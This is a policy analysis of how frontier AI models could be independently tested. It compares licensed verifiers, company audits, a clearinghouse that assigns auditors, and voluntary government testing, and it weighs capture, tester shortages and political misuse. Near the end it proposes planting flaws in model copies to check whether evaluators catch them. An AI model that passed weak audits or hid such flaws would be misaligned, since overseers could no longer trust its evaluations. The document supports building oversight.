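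### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks, wants the government to decide how safe a model must be and to license private organisations to verify whether it is. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says verifiers must examine the models with their own tools, not just confirm that a company followed its plan. Verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people or property, with incentives such as easier access to insurance for companies that join.

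The best argument for this design is that AI changes faster than legislation. Congress could set the required level of safety once and let competing verifiers improve their methods. A government agency with a single official test might keep using it long after developers had learned to pass it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom supports, the largest developers would choose and pay their own licensed verifiers. This would give verifiers a reason to please the developers, and the bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to deter verifiers from doing so.

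This threat may be too remote to work well. Suppose a careless verifier has a 2% chance each year of a disaster that exposes its carelessness. It would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without being caught (0.98¹⁰). Somebody would need to repeat a sample of its tests to catch it sooner.

Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. That seems right, because a company that buys a certificate to impress customers wants one they will trust, but if the law requires one, it may want the cheapest one that qualifies.

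In its statement on the bill, Fathom (2026) also asked for the government to have the power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without that power, a company could leave an inadequate safeguard unfixed even if a verifier reported it twice a year.

States have started to build parts of this system. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, though SB 813 doesn't require any developer to use a verifier. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers.

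### Audits of whole companies

Tests of a single model can miss failures in the company developing it, such as staff who see a warning but don't know who is allowed to stop a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that auditors also examine a company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

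The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers would know how much the auditors took on trust. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2 is the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, and would give auditors more confidential information so that they relied less on the company's statements. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions were no longer met.

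Companies would probably pay for most audits at first. The paper recommends urgent work on other ways to fund audits, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

An audit system may not need a law to get started. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former OpenAI policy chief, expects large customers, insurers and investors to press for audits. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a bank against business interruption unless somebody had audited the AI model the bank relied on. If the audit found problems, the insurer could raise its price and the bank could switch to another AI supplier.

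This should work best for harms that customers or insurers would have to pay for. It should work less well for catastrophes, because a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer and its insurer would leave other people with most of the loss, so neither company would have enough reason to pay to prevent it.

### Keeping the money away from the choice of tester

The credit-rating industry shows what can happen when companies choose who evaluates them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on those ratings, and many of the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

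The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would still pay for the audits, but auditors would gain nothing by pleasing them.

This idea has better support than most in the debate, thanks to an experiment in India. In the state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied 473 of these factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report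 falsely that a pollution reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is much harder than measuring smoke. The economists also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the random assignment contributed. But the experiment shows that better incentives can make existing auditors more honest.

Other industries have only partly separated paying for a review from choosing the reviewer. Listed American companies pay fees that fund the board that inspects their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors. British financial regulators can go further by appointing an expert to review a firm and making the firm pay. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the outside board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. Meta doesn't control the trust, but the board depends on Meta for more money.

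The clearinghouse would have a serious gap if joining stayed optional, because a developer that wanted a friendly auditor could stay out. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a common fund. One body would decide which testers were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose among them and pay them. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the first tester could veto. Several members of the team work for evaluation organisations and might benefit from such a fund, but that doesn't make the design worse.

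Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that an independent non-profit run such a fund, partly because competitors pooling their money can raise problems under competition law.

### The case for keeping it voluntary

The US administration's voluntary approach, which includes classified tests of hacking ability, has some advantages. Officials can change it in weeks, while a badly written law might force everyone to use a poor test for years. Developers may share more with an agency that can't punish them. The five companies with CAISI agreements signed them without a law requiring it.

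Taxpayers pay for the testing. The developer chooses whether to take part, but not who does the test, and can release the model even after a bad result. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the voluntary framework but objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers because their outside work is restricted.

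| Proposal | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | What can happen after a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compulsory government test | Congress, by giving the job to CAISI | Taxpayers | The developer publishes the result and its response, and may still release the model |
| Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer must respond; the government can step in if a catastrophe is imminent |
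| Company audits at graded levels | Usually the company, with limits on shopping around | Usually the company, until somebody finds a better way | Directors see the full report; customers, insurers or regulators may act |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The main recommendations concern auditors, so penalties would need other rules |
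| Voluntary US framework | The government, if the developer takes part | Taxpayers | The developer decides |

### Are there enough testers?

The shortage of qualified testers is probably the best objection to a broad duty. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the funding of the few dozen organisations in the field, but METR has commitments of around $71 million and is probably unusually well funded.

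The available testers also tend to resemble one another. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology that evaluators and developers' staff share friends, networks and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Adding testers would help less if they all looked for the same dangers.

However, a narrow duty would need few people. Sending two teams of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, to each of five developers would take 60 people. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

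Independent testing would also take little of the developers' money. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties start at $10 billion of AI spending over three years. If five companies had each spent just that much, a fee of 0.5% of their spending would raise $250 million, or about $83 million a year. It would be harder to find people who could use the money well than to raise it.

Requiring independent tests from every business with a risky AI product would take far more testers. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to examine tools used in places such as schools and recruitment as well as frontier models, because they believe most harm to the public occurs in ordinary use. They may be right, but requiring all these checks at once would probably lead to hurried work by inexperienced testers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore recommend phasing in duties as reliable methods appear.

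If independent testing stays voluntary until there are enough testers, few firms will train staff to do it, because no developer will have to buy it. Requiring it of only the largest developers at first would create some demand without giving testers more work than they can handle.

### Delay, foreign rivals and small companies

Even a good test can delay a product if there is a queue for it. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece by amuse on the FRONTIER Act, compares the danger to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors could have the same effect as a ban.

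Testing during development should reduce the wait, and a verifier that works with a company all year doesn't have to start over at each release. Congress could also set a deadline, though missing it should perhaps trigger a short extension or an emergency review instead of OpenAI's automatic permission.

Supporters of voluntary testing worry that foreign developers will gain if compulsory testing delays American ones. A US law can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model in China, but it can affect who sells to Americans. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that compulsory review could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the US market. That would protect American developers from competition, at some cost to their customers. Governments can already test open models without their developers' help, as UK AISI and CAISI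 did with Kimi K3.

American companies that fear being the only ones under strict rules will find little reassurance in the European Union. When OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory rules in September, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that the company's plan was close to a system Europe had "just agreed to thin out".

Smaller American companies could suffer too. A $5 million assessment (an invented figure) would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earned $5 billion, but half if it earned $10 million. So it is reasonable to be suspicious when the largest developers ask for regulation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's motives are probably a mixture of genuine concern and business interest.

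The FRONTIER Act deals with much of this by applying verification only to very large developers. Amuse acknowledges that, but fears that scarce verifiers will still control who can compete. This could happen if customers start to expect a certificate from every developer. Amuse suggests publishing waiting times, letting developers carry valid evidence from one assessor to another, and giving written reasons for a failure. These remedies are sensible under almost any of the proposals. The bill already requires the Government Accountability Office to study the market for verifiers every year.

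### Could officials misuse the power?

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against companies it dislikes. Officials might delay a release after its developer criticised them, or demand changes unrelated to safety. The Decoder cites the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic as evidence that the US government is willing to pressure AI companies.

Secrecy makes such misuse harder to detect. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that most testing should be unclassified and done by a civilian agency. He says classified tests could become a "de facto mandatory permitting/licensing system" (quoted in TheZvi, 2026, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). On his view, companies may have more freedom under an open testing requirement than under a secret process they are afraid to refuse.

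The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse would still be exposed to some political pressure. Even if an administration couldn't fail a model itself, it might withdraw accreditation from auditors who passed a model it opposed or failed one from a company it favoured.

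OpenAI's plan gives officials no veto, so they couldn't abuse one, but they also couldn't stop a dangerous release. An earlier House draft by the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took a middle course by letting federal and state attorneys general ask a court to act. Going to court would slow officials down whether or not they were honest, so the government would probably still need a brief emergency power, with a quick appeal.

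### When a weak audit is worse than none

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law gives employers considerable discretion to decide that it doesn't cover their tools, so outsiders often can't tell whether a missing audit is illegal.

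A weak certificate could do more harm if it had legal value. Under Connecticut's pilot, for example, a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. An injured customer might then find it harder to win because of a test that didn't cover the relevant flaw.

This is a good reason to be careful about the wording of certificates and the legal protection they give. Kalkar and colleagues want each certificate to name the exact version and use that the assessors examined. They would also let assessors conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. But the objection applies to voluntary certificates too, because a company can volunteer for an easy test and advertise the result.

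### What evidence would settle it?

The two sides disagree partly about facts, and some of those facts would not be very hard to collect.

Developers and their critics disagree about whether payment affects testers' findings. A regulator could test this by giving the same model to two teams, one chosen by the developer and one chosen at random, with equal time and access. If the teams chosen by developers repeatedly reported fewer serious flaws, that would be a strong reason to stop developers from choosing their testers. A clearinghouse would be less urgent if the two teams' reports agreed across many models.

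It is also unclear how many testers are good enough for a compulsory system. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip test samples into routine work to check their analysts' accuracy, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend something similar for AI evaluators. A developer could plant a flaw in a copy of a model and ask several teams to find it. If most accredited teams missed such flaws, a law that relied on those teams would mainly provide false reassurance.

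Agencies and developers could help settle the dispute over delay by recording when each test began and ended, and when the model was otherwise ready for release. The same records would show whether small developers waited longer than large ones.

Supporters of voluntary testing expect developers to keep cooperating even when it is against their interests. To check this, the public would need to know which models developers had submitted, which they had held back, how long the testers had, and what the developers changed afterwards. If the largest developers kept giving full access for several years, even after embarrassing reports, the case for compulsory testing would be much weaker.
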